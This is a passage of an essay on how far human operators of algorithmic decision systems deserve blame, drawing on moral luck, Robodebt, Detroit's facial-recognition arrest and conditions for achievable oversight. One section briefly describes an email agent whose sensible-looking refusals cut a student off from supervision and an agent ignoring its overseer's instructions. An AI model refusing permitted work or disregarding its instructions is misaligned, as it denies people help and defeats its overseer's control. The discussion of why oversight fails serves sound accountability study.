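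Some lapses of attention are also more blameworthy than others. Greenberg argues, against Hart, that failing to use a capacity does not by itself show anything bad about a person, and that a lapse deserves blame only if it reveals ill will or too little concern for others. An officer who chooses a football match over families' incomes shows too little concern for them, but one whose mind wanders at the two-hundredth file of the day may have cared about them throughout.

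Greenberg also describes Joseph Raz's idea that people are responsible for lapses only within their "domain of secure competence", the range of things they can do without excessive effort. Noticing a mismatched payslip early in the day is probably within that range, but staying alert through eight hours of mostly correct recommendations probably isn't. Greenberg thinks Raz's account needs the same addition as Hart's, but together the two ideas imply that people should find out what took an operator's attention before blaming the operator for inattention.

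### Moral luck

Ben and Carl behaved identically, and they differ only in where the error happened to be. If Carl is to blame for a family's loss and Ben is not, their difference in blame is due to luck. This conflicts with the Control Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes as limiting moral assessment to what depends on factors under our control.

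In the standard example, which Susan Wolf takes up in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, a truck driver who has put off a brake inspection runs over a child. Another driver may be just as negligent but get home safely because no child was in the road.

One solution is to separate how much blame people deserve from how many things they deserve it for. Carl is to blame for more things than Ben, but not necessarily to a higher degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman even denies that consequences add anything to the degree of blame, including consequences the person foresaw. US criminal law often departs from this view, punishing murder more heavily than attempted murder, for example. But the Model Penal Code, a set of proposals for reforming that law, prescribes equal punishment for at least some attempts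 and completed crimes.

Zimmerman's view seems right, at least for workplace discipline. A department that wants to stop officers from approving files unread should treat Ben and Carl alike, along with any colleague who watched the same match but happened to receive no wrong recommendations. If managers look for neglect only after a family complains, they will mostly discipline officers who were unlucky. Carl's family still has a complaint against him that Ben's family doesn't have against Ben, because Carl could have saved their income by looking up.

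Luck in circumstances is a harder problem. Carl might have been a conscientious officer in a department that gave him forty files a day, and he didn't choose the caseload. That is a reason for some leniency but not a complete excuse. Thomas Nagel, who started the modern debate with Bernard Williams, pointed out that nobody fully controls their circumstances, their character or the causes of their choices. If every such factor cancelled blame, nobody could be blamed, including the managers who set the caseload.

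### Blame for an earlier choice

Anna could not have found the error in the time she had, but she might still deserve blame if her own earlier conduct was the reason. Philosophers call this *tracing*. The usual example is a drunk driver, who can't steer properly by the time of the crash but could have stopped drinking earlier. In the treadmill case, John might have thrown away the instruction booklet from his employer, or failed to ask a colleague to show him around. Holly Smith calls such conduct a "benighting act" because it causes the person's later ignorance.

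Suppose the department had run a course that taught officers to spot a mismatched employment record in thirty seconds, and Anna had skipped it to go shopping. The two minutes she spent checking carefully would not excuse her, because she could have attended, had a duty to do so, and could have foreseen that missing the course would make her worse at finding errors.

Some philosophers would still excuse Anna unless she knew that skipping the course was wrong. Zimmerman and others argue that blame for a benighting act requires the same awareness as blame for anything else. If Anna didn't think about the consequences of skipping the course, her critic has to find an even earlier choice that explains why she didn't, and will rarely find one that was deliberately wrong. This argument is hard to accept in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a babysitter forgets about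 an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy despite not thinking of the allergy at all. The argument would also excuse any manager who set a quota of 240 without stopping to do the arithmetic.

Tracing does not justify blaming an operator whom nobody told about the system's limits. If there was no course and the vendor kept its error rates confidential, Anna made no earlier choice that explains her ignorance. She has some duty to ask questions, as John did at the fitness centre, but no duty to discover what nobody would have told her. An investigator who traces her inability to its source will find that it came from the caseload, which somebody in the department chose.

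Someone who could not have done a job can also be blamed for taking it on. If a surgeon attempts an operation far beyond her training and it goes wrong, "ought implies can" does not excuse her, because she could have declined. An operator may be in a similar position if she knows she has time for only forty full checks in an eight-hour day but signs that she has done 240. By signing, she may help persuade managers and claimants that a safeguard exists when it doesn't.

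This argument is strongest against someone with a real choice, such as a contractor who wins review work by promising full checks at a price that pays for two minutes each. It is much weaker against a clerk whose department added the software to her existing job. She didn't apply to oversee it, she may have needed months to learn that the checks were impossible, and she might have lost her job if she had refused.

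Hart admitted that legal excuses are worth little to people too poor to benefit from them, and suggested that the law might also have to excuse "gross forms of economic necessity". His example was a person whom starvation drives to steal. Few salaried officers are that desperate, so fear of losing a salary should usually reduce blame without removing it, and reduce it further where other work is scarce. (If the scheme is unjust in itself, staff may have stronger duties to refuse.)

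Short of resigning, most operators can also tell a manager in writing that the checks can't be done, and decline to certify checks they haven't made. An officer who does this and then carries on under orders has met most of the obligation. One who stays silent because the last person to complain was dismissed has a substantial excuse. Suppose Anna had known for a year and kept quiet under a manager who would have listened. She would deserve some blame for her silence, but she would share the blame for the family's loss only if speaking up would probably have prevented it. The same reasoning explains why Ben's inattention did not make him responsible for his family's loss.

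### Four views of the operator's responsibility

The view that whoever has the final say should bear full responsibility has more merit than critics of moral crumple zones tend to allow. The final decision is the last chance to prevent the harm, and operators who can't blame anyone else have a strong reason to read the file. The family also gets a named person to hold responsible, rather than a whole organisation. The view can still hold the department responsible too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* says responsibility is "not a pie", so one party's share does not shrink because another's grows. But the view treats Anna exactly like Carl, because it assumes that anyone with the authority to decide is also able to judge the case. That is reasonable for a judge who has held a full hearing, but false for an officer who has two minutes.

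Placing all responsibility on the organisation is right in Anna's case, because the department chose the software and the caseload and could change both. If it replaced Anna, her successor would miss the same errors. Under this view, though, Carl is also blameless, even though he ignored a payslip in plain sight. It is also hard to see why claimants should want a human reviewer who could never be blamed for carelessness. And blaming "the department" can mean blaming nobody in particular, although some person set the caseload. Canada's directive reduces that danger by giving a named senior official the duty to assess the system.

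Green's tempered accountability lies between these views and handles mixed cases better than either, but it still needs two changes. The first is that it should ask whether the operator could have caught the particular error, as well as whether the job made oversight feasible. Green's two conditions, that the system is fit for use and that overseeing it is feasible, describe the arrangement as a whole. If bad conditions reduced the blame for every error, Carl would be blamed less for an error that was easy to see even in a badly run office.

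The other solution is to accept that an operator can deserve no blame and still be answerable. Green's refusal to grant operators complete immunity is wrong if it means that Anna must always carry some blame, because she did nothing to deserve any.

The remaining view is that operators may, or should, take responsibility without being at fault. In Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck*, a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Most people would think less of him if he felt nothing. Wolf argues that it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions generously, beyond the exact limits of one's fault. If Anna tells the family that she approved the decision, is sorry, and will help restore their payments, she behaves better than someone who correctly says it wasn't her fault and hangs up.

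*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further and treats answering for a harm as a duty, even for people who were not at fault. David Shoemaker had objected that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. The paper adopts a reply by Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors, that an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough to make a person answerable, even if the particular harm was unforeseeable.

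That reply supports a duty on the department much better than a duty on Anna. The department could have tested the software, lowered the caseload or bought something else, while Anna could do little more than read carefully and complain. She can explain what she did in her two minutes, but only her managers can explain why she had so little time. Telling operators that they *should* accept responsibility for harms they couldn't prevent is also risky, because a generous apology can end up in a personnel file as an admission. It is safer to require only an explanation and let operators decide whether to apologize.

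### Does excusing operators leave nobody to blame?

One worry is that excusing operators will leave nobody responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He argued that machines that learn from experience can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control. If responsibility requires control and knowledge, nobody is responsible when such a machine does harm.

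Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to others what happened and why. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an account of a decision from a public authority. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci traced these gaps to organisations and laws as well as to learning machines.

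Excusing Anna does not open a culpability gap, because the problem was foreseeable and did not come from an unpredictable learning machine. Reviewing 240 files at twelve minutes each takes 48 hours, so anyone who did that sum would have known that the officers could not finish in a day. Blaming Anna would only draw attention away from the person who should have done the sum. This failure by the department is closer to an active responsibility gap, which blaming officers afterwards would not fix.

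A real culpability gap, in which harm occurs but nobody is to blame, is rarer. Suppose a department tests its software thoroughly, gives each officer enough time for a full check, and monitors the results. The software then makes an error of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, and a diligent officer misses it. Nobody has done wrong. People already accept that this can happen with other harms, such as when a dog runs in front of a careful driver. The department would still owe the family an explanation and probably money.

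Software agents that carry out long tasks on their own make the problem harder, because a person can't review each step without losing the benefit of delegating. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes overseeing the agent largely before and after it acts. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. She sets an agenda in advance, with rules, priorities and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the records and revises the agenda. She might discover that a week of sensible-looking refusals has cut a student off from supervision.

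An operator is open to blame if she set a careless agenda for the agent or never read its records. If she did both tasks well and the agent ignored her instructions, the provider must answer for the harm. If everyone did their work well and harm still followed, she owes an explanation but is not to blame. The paper concludes that having too many responsible parties is a likelier problem than having none.

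This closes the accountability gap by moving the judgment to a point where someone has time to think. It helps less with benefits officers, because the research leader chose her agent and writes its instructions, whereas an officer who reviews a department's software usually does neither. The paper limits its analysis to a single person in charge, and leaves out cases in which several people share oversight or the party in charge is an institution. It also accepts that luck still plays a part, since even a careful agenda may not cover the case that arises. But its standard is useful for judging departments, because it counts the decision to deploy as part of oversight. The paper holds that if nobody can make a system fit for effective oversight, the duty is to hold off using it. On that reasoning, the managers' fault in Anna's case began before she opened the file.

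## Was the system fit to be used at all?

The department chose its software before Anna reviewed any of its recommendations, so an investigation of her case should begin with that choice. If the department should never have used the software to decide whether families keep their income, it would have been in the wrong even if Anna had reviewed every file perfectly.

Investigators also have a practical reason to ask this question first. If they begin with the operator and find a lapse, they already have an explanation for the harm and little reason to ask who chose the system.

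### How oversight makes a bad system acceptable

When an agency proposes to use an algorithm for important decisions, people often object that it will make mistakes, treat some groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances. Any of these could be a good reason not to use it. A rule requiring human oversight seems to answer all these objections, because a person will be there to catch mistakes and make exceptions. Fewer people then object, and the agency goes ahead with a system that has the same faults as before. Green argues that human oversight offers false reassurance, since most of the evidence suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly.

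The rule also moves accountability from the people who chose the system to the staff who work with it. One of Green's examples is Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public worried about its limitations, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. The managers who adopted the algorithm can then take the credit if it does well and say that an adviser should have caught the error if it does badly.

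Green thinks oversight would cause this problem even if people were good at it. Suppose police use facial recognition to track everyone who attends a protest, and officers correct every false match. The surveillance now works better, and critics will find it harder to argue that the police shouldn't be doing it at all.

Courts can also rely on human oversight to allow an algorithm they have doubts about. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a program that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, at sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, and that relying on them might violate due process. It allowed them anyway, provided that judges kept their discretion and received a list of concerns raised about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court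 "would have imposed the same sentence regardless".

Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. This overlooks that a score could make no difference to Loomis and still help in other cases. Green's other criticism is harder to answer. The court doubted the quality of the program, and a list of general warnings doesn't tell a judge whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. A trial judge who relies on a bad score will appear to have made the mistake alone, although the state's highest court approved the program despite its doubts.

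### A test for fitness

Green argues that agencies should decide whether an algorithm is appropriate before anyone discusses who will oversee it. He thinks some uses should be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is, including police facial recognition and predictive policing, which several American jurisdictions have banned. Many governments would disagree about which uses to prohibit. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act prohibited social scoring by public authorities, but it permitted, as "high-risk", most of the uses that a coalition of 62 civil-society organisations wanted to ban.

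For any other use, the agency should ask how much human discretion the decision needs. Algorithms apply rules that someone fixed in advance, so they suit decisions that follow clear rules, such as adding up a claimant's payslips. They are a poor fit for decisions in which someone must weigh conflicting aims in circumstances nobody could classify beforehand, such as whether to take a child away from a parent.

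The agency should also ask whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for what is at stake. This requires rigorously testing whether its predictions are accurate and fair on the actual task. It also requires a sound measure of what the algorithm is meant to predict. COMPAS, for example, predicts arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Outsiders should be able to examine the source code, the training data and how the vendor developed the algorithm. Tests should be stricter when errors would do more harm.

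Green combines discretion and trustworthiness into four recommendations:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide without the algorithm. |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely. | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

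Anna's department would probably fail this test. Checking income against fixed rules needs little discretion, but the software gets one recommendation in twenty wrong, and a mistake can leave a family with nothing. The department would therefore need research showing that officers make better decisions with the software than without it. According to the table, if the software were much more reliable, less human involvement would be better, because too much could make the decisions worse.

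The test has no numerical thresholds, and Green describes the four cells as the extremes of a continuous range, so two honest people could disagree about where the department's software belongs. Much depends on how accurate officers are without the software. A five per cent error rate is poor if officers working alone get two per cent of cases wrong, and good if they get ten per cent wrong.

### Proof and approval before use

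If a person is supposed to oversee the algorithm, Green also wants evidence that people can do it. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then run experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the oversight policies Green surveyed required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before use.

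The agency would publish its case in writing and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology after a discussion at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

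Green puts the burden of proof on the agency because existing evidence suggests that human oversight usually fails. An agency that promises it will work this time should have to show why. The agency is also in the best position to run the tests, whereas a claimant who suspects the software is faulty may have only one letter to go on.

A written justification would also help investigators after a failure, because it would put the names of the people who chose the software on record alongside the officer's.

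### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Facial recognition software wrongly matched an image from the store's surveillance footage to the driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. Metro Times reports that police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

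The mistake could have been caught twice between the match and the arrest. The detective could have investigated further, but Green writes that the arrest rested solely on the match, which was clearly wrong. A magistrate judge then had to approve the warrant. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, sued on Williams's behalf. According to its page *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the application. If so, this second human check failed because the detective had withheld relevant facts.

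All three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did Detroit's police chief, who told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that the cause was "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

The chief was right that a better investigation could have prevented this arrest. A detective who had compared Williams carefully with the images, or asked where he was on the day of the theft, might well have ruled him out.

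But the chief had also acknowledged, in 2020, that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Taken literally, this means only four of every 100 people it identifies are the right person. If detectives cleared 90 per cent of the innocent suspects and none of the guilty ones, they would still arrest about ten innocent people for every four guilty ones. Even if they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent, about one arrest in five would be a mistake. The chief's figure may have been rough, but a police force that believes anything close to it is relying on its detectives to be almost perfect.

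Only the leadership could decide whether to use such a system. Green points out that police in Detroit, the American city with the largest share of Black residents, adopted facial recognition despite opposition from many residents and evidence that it was less accurate on Black faces. The leadership also decided what to tell officers about it. The ACLU says the city had no policy on facial recognition when officers arrested Williams and had not trained them in the dangers of misusing it. In a statement that WXYZ published, the police department said officers had been following its general policies on technology, suspect identification and arrests, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards. Both sides therefore seem to agree that officers had no specific rules for facial recognition then.

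*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* adds that the agreement includes training on the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court will supervise compliance for four years. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and a more careful detective could have spared Williams his 30 hours in custody. But these terms cover training, department policy and past cases, which were outside that detective's control.

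The settlement limits police use of facial recognition but doesn't end it. Green would ban it outright. One can fault Detroit's leaders without accepting that view, because they gave officers a tool that was usually wrong and no specific rules for using it.

### Staff inside Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, began as a pilot in 2015. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. This works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000.

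She then had to prove that the figure was wrong, perhaps years later. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), Centrelink, the benefits agency, had previously used its legal powers to help people obtain payslips and bank statements. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

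Officials had raised both problems before the scheme began. A government summary of the later public inquiry, released by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) under freedom of information law, describes a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. It found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that such debts might not comply with the law. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised against the plan, and the department thought the plan would need new legislation.

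The inquiry concluded that Human Services had apparently dealt with these objections by deleting references to averaging from its brief to the minister. The proposal that then went to a Cabinet committee included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

Front-line staff also objected. From early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk of her concerns about averaging, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that she warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted. According to the inquiry, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent, but the scheme continued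 until November 2019.

Official investigations eventually focused on the people who had designed and run the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former officials and found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. They included two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell with 12 breaches and Renée Leon with 13, according to SBS. The law allowed sanctions only against current employees, so only four people received penalties, which ranged from reprimands to demotions. Some of those who had already left might have been dismissed if they had still been employed.

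Investigators repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame others, including junior staff, for their own inaction. Many respondents, almost all of them senior executives, also said they had been too busy to examine the scheme's risks. One received an average of 4,000 emails a month, which the investigators accepted was excessive. But being busy is a weaker excuse for an executive than for Anna, because an executive can delegate work, drop less important projects or delay a launch.

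On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced the result of a separate investigation into six people (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison (The Point, 2026).

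Wilson had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. Having objected once did not excuse her for misleading the Ombudsman two years later.

### When to report, refuse or resign

Few front-line staff could have known that Robodebt was unlawful. The inquiry found no evidence that even the two officials who developed the idea, neither of them a lawyer, knew in 2014 that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful. But an officer doesn't need legal training to notice that the system is billing people for wages they never earned. Someone who keeps seeing the same error has a duty to report it, because reporting usually takes little effort and managers may never look at an individual file.

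A senior official who receives such a report has a heavier duty than an officer like Taylor because the official, unlike her, can change the scheme. Mulgan (2024) argues in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that public servants must obey the law and clearly advise ministers against breaking it. He places major responsibility for the scheme's illegality on senior departmental leaders and on the heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

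A 2013 law already lets Australian public servants report wrongdoing to managers, integrity units and officers authorised to receive disclosures, and protects them from reprisals. The Australian Public Service Commission found that some concerns may not qualify for these routes, and recommended a way to raise them outside an employee's usual chain of command. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting front-line staff while designing new programmes and giving managers a process for responding to their feedback. Without such a process, an agency can keep making an error even after an officer has done her duty by reporting it.

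Refusing is a stronger step, and the duty to refuse usually applies to particular acts. An officer who knows a claimant does not owe a debt should not approve it, even if she has already complained about the scheme, because her complaint won't help the person who gets the bill. She can still process the files that are correct. If she only suspects an error, she can ask for the payslips or pass the file to someone with time to check. She can generally rely on a senior lawyer's assurance that a method is lawful, but that assurance does not justify approving a figure that is plainly wrong.

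Front-line staff rarely have a duty to resign. An officer who resigns loses her income, and her replacement may be less careful with claimants. She has a duty to resign when her job consists of little except wrongful acts she cannot avoid. A department head has a stronger duty to resign if ministers insist on an unlawful scheme, because staying lends the scheme authority and leaving could force ministers to explain themselves.

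### Judging fitness without hindsight

One objection to Green's approach is that people often disagree about whether a system is fit for use, or find out only after it has failed. An investigator should therefore judge the decision to use a system by the evidence that leaders had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time. Robodebt fails this lenient standard because the department's own analysis had shown in 2014 that averaging was unreliable. An agency that never tested its system also can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the errors.

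If an agency tests its system properly, publishes the results and wins approval, its leaders may have acted reasonably in using it, even if experts still disagree about that decision and it turns out to be wrong. An operator who works with the system in good faith has an even better excuse, because she relied on a reasonable decision that was not hers to make. Uncertainty about the system's fitness can therefore reduce the leaders' blame without increasing the operator's.

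Requiring proof in advance can also leave people with worse decisions during the delay. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. He would require proof only when the stakes are above some high threshold, which limits this harm but does not remove it.

Approval by ministers or voters does not prove that a system is fit, either. Ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a document that obscured how it worked. Publishing the method would have let welfare lawyers challenge it sooner, but voters may support a harsh system if it targets a group they distrust. The inquiry found that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given the opposite impression for years.

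### Careless work with an unfit system

The other objection is that an unfit system does not excuse a separate act of carelessness. This is correct, for the same reason that a heavy caseload did not excuse Carl. An investigator can identify such acts by asking whether the operator's conduct would have been wrong even if the system had been fit for use. Misleading a magistrate would be wrong even if the match had come from a nearly perfect program. If the allegation against the Detroit detective is true, the software's error rate does not reduce the detective's blame.

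The blame for relying too heavily on the match, by contrast, depends on what the detective knew. A detective who had heard the chief's figure of 96 per cent would have had a strong reason to look for other evidence, and would deserve more blame for failing to do so than someone working with a reliable system. A detective whom nobody had trained or warned would deserve less.

Disciplining the detective and the commanding officer may therefore have been justified. But it did not support the chief's claim that facial recognition hadn't failed, because the software had identified the wrong man before either of them made a mistake.

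## Could the oversight have been done?

The Detroit detective could have looked for other evidence before relying on the match, but many operators have nothing else to check. Green's second condition is that it was reasonable to expect the oversight. An investigator can test this by asking whether a competent, diligent person could have caught the error with the time, information, training and authority that the operator actually had. Oversight that passes this test is *achievable*. Most of the evidence needed to apply the test will be in the employer's files.

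### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why oversight fails. She noticed that companies install an automatic controller because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it works well. The person can't follow the computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

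Bainbridge also saw that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part. Meanwhile, the operators' skills deteriorate. Elish made much the same point about the pilots of Air France 447.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so oversight is not always impossible. A clerk who could never match the software's speed can still notice, as Carl could have, that a payslip contradicts the summary. Oversight becomes impossible when the operator has nothing to compare the output with, or no chance to make the comparison.

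Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose list the EDPS adopts, hold that an operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the power to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides the information requirement into three parts, since the warning signs must be available and the operator must notice them and interpret them correctly.

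Together, these frameworks give an investigator five things to check for: information that reveals the error, enough time, competence, authority to override without penalty, and a workable way to intervene. Intentions matter too, but they are part of the operator's own conduct. Several of the false assumptions on the EDPS's list take one of these five for granted. For example, organisations assume that operators know what to do, or that someone with the title of reviewer has the power to decide.

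### Information and time

An operator can catch an error only if something on the screen, or within reach, reveals it. Nothing in Anna's summary indicated that the employment record belonged to someone else. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that omissions are harder to spot than visible errors. A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy looks as complete as one for a patient who has no allergies.

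Vendors often respond to this problem by having the system explain its results. An explanation may not show what the system got wrong, and it can make a bad result more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A department therefore can't point to a box headed "reasons" on Anna's screen as proof that she had the information she needed.

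The best record for judging whether the operator could have caught the error is a copy of what she saw, along with the software version and a list of the other databases she could open. An investigator who sees only the corrected file will probably find the error obvious, because someone has already pointed it out.

Time is easier to measure. Whether reviewers had enough of it can be estimated from the caseload, the staffing, the performance targets and the time a proper check takes, preferably found by timing people on real files. Software can also log how long each file stays open, but ten seconds on a file may mean either that the reviewer had only ten seconds or that she had ten minutes and didn't use them.

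In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests. The findings come from a news organisation and not from a court. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read most of the files. Whether a doctor who wanted to read them could have done so depends on what Cigna expected and how it treated slow reviewers. The evidence on Robodebt is clearer on this point, since the performance targets there favoured volume over accuracy.

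Hurry may also affect how well people judge the files they do read. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct judgments for wrong AI advice at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The finding on severity is tentative because the sample was small, but it suggests that halving the time for a check may remove more than half its value.

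### Competence, authority and a way to intervene

The content of operators' training is more useful evidence of their competence than the attendance lists employers tend to offer. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily or to miss what it fails to flag. In the Basque Country, police and judges reportedly didn't have enough training to interpret the scores from a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and some followed them uncritically.

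An investigator should ask for the course material, the operator's results on test files, and some evidence that the operator still practises doing the job without the software. How much skill people lose through lack of practice is uncertain, at least in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few raised the problem and none had systematically tracked it over time.

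Formal authority to overrule an algorithm means little if using it gets people into trouble. Employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, may have faced even stronger pressure than the advisers in the Polish job centres. The company's software predicted how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. A lawsuit filed the same year alleges that staff who departed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth has said that the software is a guide and doesn't decide coverage. If the allegations are true, an employee could have had all the information, time and skill she needed and still been unable to help the patient.

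Even if no rule forbids overrides, pressure to serve the employer's interests may mean that operators make very few that cost it money. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system that had two versions, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

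The penalty can also come from the courts. Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Similarly, the mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing what an AI had found.

The relevant records are performance reviews, managers' messages, and accounts of what happened to people who overrode the system. The override rate alone can mislead. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could reflect rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would also agree with a system that often if it were wrong five per cent of the time. An auditor therefore has to check whether reviewers overrode the system when it was wrong.

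Pressing "reject" also has to take effect before the harm does, and it can't take so much effort that operators avoid it. If every rejection required a form that took 24 minutes to fill in, Anna would have time for two fewer full checks for each error she stopped. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of failure. The plane had a system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Boeing had told pilots little about it and trained them inadequately, and they hesitated or struggled to override it before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Useful records include the number of steps in an override, the delay before it takes effect, and any tests of the stop function.

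A single missing condition can make an error impossible to catch, even if the employer met the other four. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for deployers to record who oversees what, and with which powers and signals. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. After a failure, a completed template provides much of the evidence on whether staff could have done the oversight, and a deployer that kept no records has little basis for claiming that they could.

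### How many errors could Anna have caught?

In 480 minutes, at 12 minutes each, Anna can fully check 40 of the day's 240 recommendations, about 12 of which are wrong. Suppose that a full check catches 90 per cent of errors. If she picks her 40 files at random, they will contain about a sixth of the errors, and her best achievable detection rate is:

(40 ÷ 240) × 0.9 = 15 per cent

Now suppose that half of the errors fall in 40 files that she can recognise as risky, perhaps because the claimant has a common name and has recently changed jobs. If she spends her day on those files, the rate is:

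0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent

In both cases, the rate is the share of errors in the files she can check, multiplied by the share of errors that a check catches. The table adds two variations.

| How the files are reviewed | Full checks a day | Errors caught, out of 12 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna checks files at random | 40 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Anna checks the risky files, which she recognises instantly | 40 | 5.4 | 45% |
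| Anna checks the risky files, but needs 30 seconds per file to sort all 240 | 30 | 4.1 | 34% |
| Six officers check every file | 240 | 10.8 | 90% |

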